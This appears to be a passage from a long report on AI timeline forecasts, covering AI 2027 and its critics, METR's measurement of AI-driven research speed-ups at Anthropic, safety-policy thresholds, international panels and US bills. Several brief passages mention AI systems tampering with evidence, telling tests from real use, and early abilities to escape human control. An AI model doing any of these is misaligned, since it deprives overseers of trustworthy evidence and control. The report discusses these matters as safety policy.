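In the preferred method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, but the program never used it. Instead, the program used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the curve suggested. The forecasters also used judgement to estimate how long the remaining obstacles would take, and those estimates made up more than half of the total wait.

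The publicity was a problem too, because a graph on the website and on social media used a curve that did not come from the model. The graph seemed to show recent AI systems following the group's forecast. Lifland said the curve was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that forecasters should include every important factor, even if they can estimate it only by intuition, and that their model was still the best available.

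They were right that leaving a factor out can also bias a forecast. A model that omits AI's help with research in effect sets that help to zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also argued that titotal had asked the model to match past data too closely. But titotal's main complaint still holds. Readers who saw the simulations and detailed graphs could easily think that the dates came mostly from data, when they depended heavily on a few judgements. Lifland conceded that the number of adjustable parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

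### How the dates moved

Lifland's revised model of mid-2025 gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, though it put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 per cent. The group later replaced the model and began publishing regular updates.

| When | Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* story | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| June 2025 | Lifland's revised model | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2029 and 2030 |
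| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole group | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

An "automated coder" is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the later date in the August row does not mean that Kokotajlo now expected slower progress.

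These changes were based on both measurements and impressions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the date earlier partly because METR's data showed faster growth, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a simple extrapolation with four-month doublings, the shorter horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

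By August the group was openly dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding, or which one. titotal had made much the same objection a year earlier. The three added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Checking AI 2027's claims

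The story contained many dated claims, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with what had happened.

| Claim | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

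Overall, they found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026 when more data came in. They judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule. For instance, the story correctly predicted that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming.

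The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, but they published the full list so that others could redo them. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent in the first report. The faulty graph also caused confusion, because the 80 per cent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

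By November 2026, new evidence about Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario overestimated progress in its first year but may have underestimated how soon AI would begin to contribute to research. It will still be wrong about its main event if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, let alone superintelligence.

### Comparison with World3

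In both *AI 2027* and *The Limits to Growth*, the shape of a few curves largely determined the conclusion. The Sussex researchers delayed World3's collapse by letting technology keep improving, and titotal delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by fitting a different curve to the same data. The *AI 2027* timeline program was only about 300 lines long, but its developers, like World3's, had to guess some of the most important numbers.

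A good fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecast, both for World3 and for AI timeline models. Four World3 runs matched the data up to 2020 but ended very differently, and two growth curves that now match METR's measurements give entirely different forecast years.

Readers of *The Limits to Growth* and *AI 2027* also had reason to mistake a scenario for a prediction. The MIT team denied that its runs were predictions but wrote that growth would certainly stop within a century. According to titotal, none of the *AI 2027* forecasters had 2027 as their median date for superintelligence, but their website called the scenario their "best guess". Herman Kahn had explained that the most probable single scenario could still be very unlikely, but readers can easily miss this when the title names a year.

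The differences are at least as important. The MIT team published its full technical report two years after its popular book, but the *AI 2027* group released its program from the start, so titotal could find that the program did not use a curve shown in the write-up. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another outsider's experiments with the same program, including one that set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most common date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

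Timeline models also get feedback much sooner than World3 did. World3's runs began to separate clearly only around 2020, almost fifty years after *The Limits to Growth* was published. New AI systems appear every few weeks, and METR has often added several measurements in a month. The *AI 2027* group graded its claims about the first year within ten months of publication.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were also quicker to correct their models publicly and more generous to critics, one of whom they paid. Forrester and the MIT team answered their critics but mostly defended their models.

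These advantages cover only part of the forecast. Measurements of coding ability can show within months that a growth rate is wrong, but not whether an AI that does all of a company's research would become superintelligent in a year, or whether it would then try to kill people. Frequent revision shows how uncertain the forecast always was, but dates that move from 2027 to 2030 and back in a year and a half are a poor basis for planning a law or a power station, which takes longer than that to prepare.

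### Faster progress at Anthropic

The group's latest revision rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, mostly ones with clear goals and checkable answers. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points in the following year, 1.9 times as fast.

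The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. Four-fifths of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

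Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopted that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4 per cent chance for November 2026. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion does not depend on one curve. But these methods rely on much of the same recent evidence, and the group published in a hurry and warned of possible errors.

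In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's report, explains why a doubling of overall progress would be such a large change. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better software, so if that computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

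The agreement between these figures is encouraging, although the staff were reporting their own productivity and Cotra's calculation is very uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning or easily challenge the 80 per cent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe what was missing. The measurements are much better than those behind the *AI 2027* program, but the program was more open to outside checking.

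METR's public tests of models from several companies also show rapid growth, so progress is very probably faster than it was in 2025. It is less certain how much of the increase comes from AI and whether the increase will reinforce itself. If each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner, the forecast dates could move closer very quickly. But if computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck, researchers could be ten times as productive and still have to wait for results.

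### Where forecasters disagree in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among those who now expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

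The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Much of the same evidence fits both forecasts, since both allow for very fast progress but give it different probabilities. Patel's is easier to check, because a couple of years without AI that matches the best researchers would prove it wrong.

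Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much depends on such dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, and think this will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR's tests of judgement support this, at least for current models.

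Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on many people changing how they work. A hospital has to retrain its staff and revise its procedures before a better AI helps it much. The argument is weaker for an AI company's own research, where the users are programmers who want the newest tools and managers can change the rules in a day. *AI 2027* begins in that setting. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens next, and whether an AI that had automated research could do great harm before the rest of society adapted.

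### Old arguments about technological change

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think that AI will soon remake society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether machines can really be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating or run into obstacles faster than people can remove them.

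Fisher and Severini trace the belief in acceleration back to the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s Adams derived a general law of progress from the growth of coal production and predicted that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In a more recent version, Ray Kurzweil treats each technology as an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, but assumes that a steeper one always follows. The physicist Theodore Modis replied that progress as a whole is an S-curve too. His own method had little more success. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but it has passed 90 per cent.

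This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who chooses a curve because it suits a general theory of progress. It explains the quarrel over superexponential growth quite well, since the data could not decide between the curves and each side chose the one that seemed natural to it. But Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that the debate may never have factual answers. They wrote in January 2025, before METR published its first time horizons, and Patel and the *AI 2027* group have since changed their forecasts by years because of what AI systems did. Beliefs about history matter more for the later steps, such as how quickly automated research would change the economy, for which there are still no measurements.

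Fisher and Severini also warn that believing AI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect a rival to build it will hurry to build it first. Lifland and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, and published their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments agree, a superhuman AI researcher may not appear in 2027, and in that case nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

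## Who produces AI forecasts and how governments and companies use them

AI companies forecast their own progress and act on those forecasts. Small institutes funded by donations produce many of the best-known forecasts. University researchers contribute surveys and much of the criticism, and governments have created two international panels to assess the evidence.

| Forecasters | Examples | Main source of money | Access to companies' internal data |
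|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Investors and customers | Full, for their own models |
| Forecasting institutes | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Futures Project | Grants and donations | Normally none |
| Independent evaluators | METR | Donations | Some, on terms agreed with each company |
| Academics | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Universities and research grants | Normally none |
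| Official panels | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Governments and the UN | Normally none |

People move between these groups. Cotra left a funder to join METR, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI before starting the AI Futures Project. At that time, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI dropped the threat in 2024 after the press reported it.

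### Where the money comes from

Much of the institutes' money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It employed Cotra when she wrote the biological anchors report and funded the 2023 project that brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together.

The funder also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

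Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that the study of threats to humanity's survival grew with the technology industry's money and supports its ambitions. The essay is polemical, and industry funding does not make a forecast wrong. Grba relies partly on *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. *Democratising Risk* criticised the field for concentrating on a narrow set of ideas about the future. When it came out, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it because it might put funding at risk. This is more worrying than the donations themselves, because researchers who guess which conclusions a funder would like can adjust their work without being asked.

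Coefficient Giving can reply that it pays people who disagree with it. Half the participants in the 2023 project were sceptics. That year Coefficient Giving also held an essay competition on AI risk and gave both first prizes to essays that gave reasons to worry less. One argued that investors did not seem to expect powerful AI soon. These are real signs of tolerance, though a competition can't show which critics gave up on the subject years earlier.

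A plainer conflict of interest involved Epoch AI, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. Epoch built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. They found out around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Epoch apologised for not telling them earlier. It said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back for its own checks.

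METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use. The access probably matters more than the free tokens, because METR could not do much of its work without access and any company can refuse it in future.

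### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned where the company's research was heading.

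The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Companies watch for this because some economic models predict that it could compress many years of progress into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways of meeting the threshold. The first is that AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has sped up dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation explains much of the increase, so that a continuing trend could bring still more acceleration.

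Anthropic defines the doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At the doubled rate, the gain in a single year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate of progress.

One good reason to let expectations count is that test scores show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work behind it, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its first filing in October that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

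But the forecast was too vague to score. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much of a speed-up it expected from them or give a date.

### What the threshold triggers

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models, but the policy commits it to ambitious security research and to systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Its internal testers are supposed to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic must submit reports on all this to outside review.

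A second, much stricter list describes what the whole industry should do. Under it, a developer would need a strong argument that nobody could cause a catastrophe with its models, not even a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive. The argument would have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

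Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it is also a forecast from a company that would lose business by pausing. The change leaves the strictest measures dependent on an agreement that does not yet exist.

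The policy still allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit, which an April revision made explicit (Anthropic, 2026). At the end of November, the company partly paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, the activity the threshold concerns.

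### What outsiders could check

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the report's survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample, and its questions were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

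In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That is less than two, but most readers of the public statement would have pictured a smaller speed-up.

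METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that by November Cotra thought the threshold had been crossed.

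METR had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its wider assessment, published on 5 November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Five days later, Anthropic based its announcement on forecasts of this kind.

If the details would help competitors, as Anthropic argues, publishing them would increase the danger that METR was studying. The details are also worth a great deal of money, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular cut was made for safety or for commercial reasons. An official who read the material in confidence could judge the cuts without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the material.

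Anthropic has taken some further steps towards openness, all of them voluntary. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk staff have. Since April, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

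### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned an international assessment of AI at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI, chairs the assessment, and British officials provide its secretariat. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

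More than 100 experts contributed to the second report. About thirty governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided the final content. They summarise published research and do not recommend particular policies.

Where experts disagree, the reports describe the disagreement instead of averaging their views. The second report described a slowdown, steady progress and sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030. It described early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would make escape possible, and noted that experts differ widely on how likely escape is in the future. It also reported that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Several companies had added safeguards because they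 could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

This caution makes the report easier for people with opposing views to accept, but a minister choosing between policies still doesn't know how much weight to give the acceleration. The report also goes out of date quickly. According to the report, AI could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR measured just over three hours at an 80 per cent success rate.

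### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers only non-military AI. Each year it is to summarize the evidence in a way that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly wanted these summaries for a series of meetings between governments, beginning in Geneva in July 2026.

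The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach. It also declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*, though it had supported the first.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
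| Who chooses the authors | Scientists whom governments elect, mostly from governments' nominees | The chair and secretariat | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who has the last word on the summary | Governments, line by line | The chair and writers | The panel |
| Fixed terms for probabilities | Yes | No | Not in its mandate |

Both AI bodies follow the IPCC in assessing existing research and leaving policy to governments, but neither has governments approve its text line by line. Skipping that step lets them work much faster and makes it harder for a government to weaken a sentence, but it also makes the result easier for governments to ignore.

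The main difference between the IPCC and an AI panel is the research available to them, and better procedures would not remove it. The IPCC can draw on models whose temperature projections others have tested over decades. An AI panel mostly has forecasts made a few years ago about systems that did not yet exist.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani report that his main reason was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

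In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The waiting period makes sense only if one expects each model to speed up development of the next.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its interests. Anthropic has given critics some grounds for suspicion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for the share sale as a business plan built on AI improving AI, from a company that would accept outside evaluators but not slow down alone. Such a company might sincerely want a rule that bound everyone, or it might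 equally want one that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

Safety advocates, by contrast, thought a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker than the main one already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). So some critics accused the company of wanting rules that were too heavy, and others accused it of wanting rules that were too light. Neither criticism shows that its forecast is wrong, because an interested party can still be right about the danger.

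### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These powers depend mainly on tests of actual models, so a legislator could support them without believing any particular AI timeline.

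Forecasts matter more for two details of the proposed SAFE AI Act. The act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so officials would need a trusted measure of that growth and some idea of where it was leading. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they did in METR's latest measurements, they will double five times in that period, making them 32 times as long. If progress slows, the delay will matter much less.

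The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This suits dangers from customers, such as someone using a model for help with weapons. It would do less about models that a company keeps for its own research, which worry Amodei.

### Patrons and secrecy, then and now

The military, governments and foundations with Cold War aims largely funded postwar futurology. AI forecasting relies more on money from technology companies and people who became rich from them. Robert Jungk's complaint about who chooses the questions still applies. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys about a thousand members of the public, but the institute chooses the questions. The UN panel's limits on nationality address part of the problem. The futures federation of the 1970s tried to do the same but largely failed.

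Governments may now see less of the evidence behind forecasts than they did in the postwar period. RAND's first Delphi study, on atomic bombs and American industry, dates from 1951. RAND did not publish an account of it until 1963, but the government had paid for the study and could read it. Today a company may hold the best evidence about AI progress, and officials may have seen no more of it than the public has. Congress also no longer has its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to examine claims about technology for it.

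### Forecasters who build what they forecast

Few postwar futurists could bring about what they predicted. Herman Kahn, for example, wrote about nuclear war but had no control over nuclear weapons. Many AI forecasters, by contrast, work or used to work at the companies whose progress they forecast. Current employees see new models months before outsiders do and know what their employers plan to spend.

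Inside knowledge seems to help. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published its higher figure. But RAND's space panel also had inside knowledge, and its forecast of a Moon base was wrong.

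Insiders also have more to gain or lose, but their interests don't always favor hype. A company selling shares has reason to promise rapid progress, while one hoping to avoid regulation has reason to play it down. METR found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. Investors can sue over misleading statements in the later filing, a safeguard that most forecasts lack.

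Anthropic can also directly change the outcome of its own forecast, whereas RAND's panels could do so mainly by influencing other people. A company that predicts faster research in its own laboratories can make the prediction come true by buying more computers, or make it fail by slowing down.
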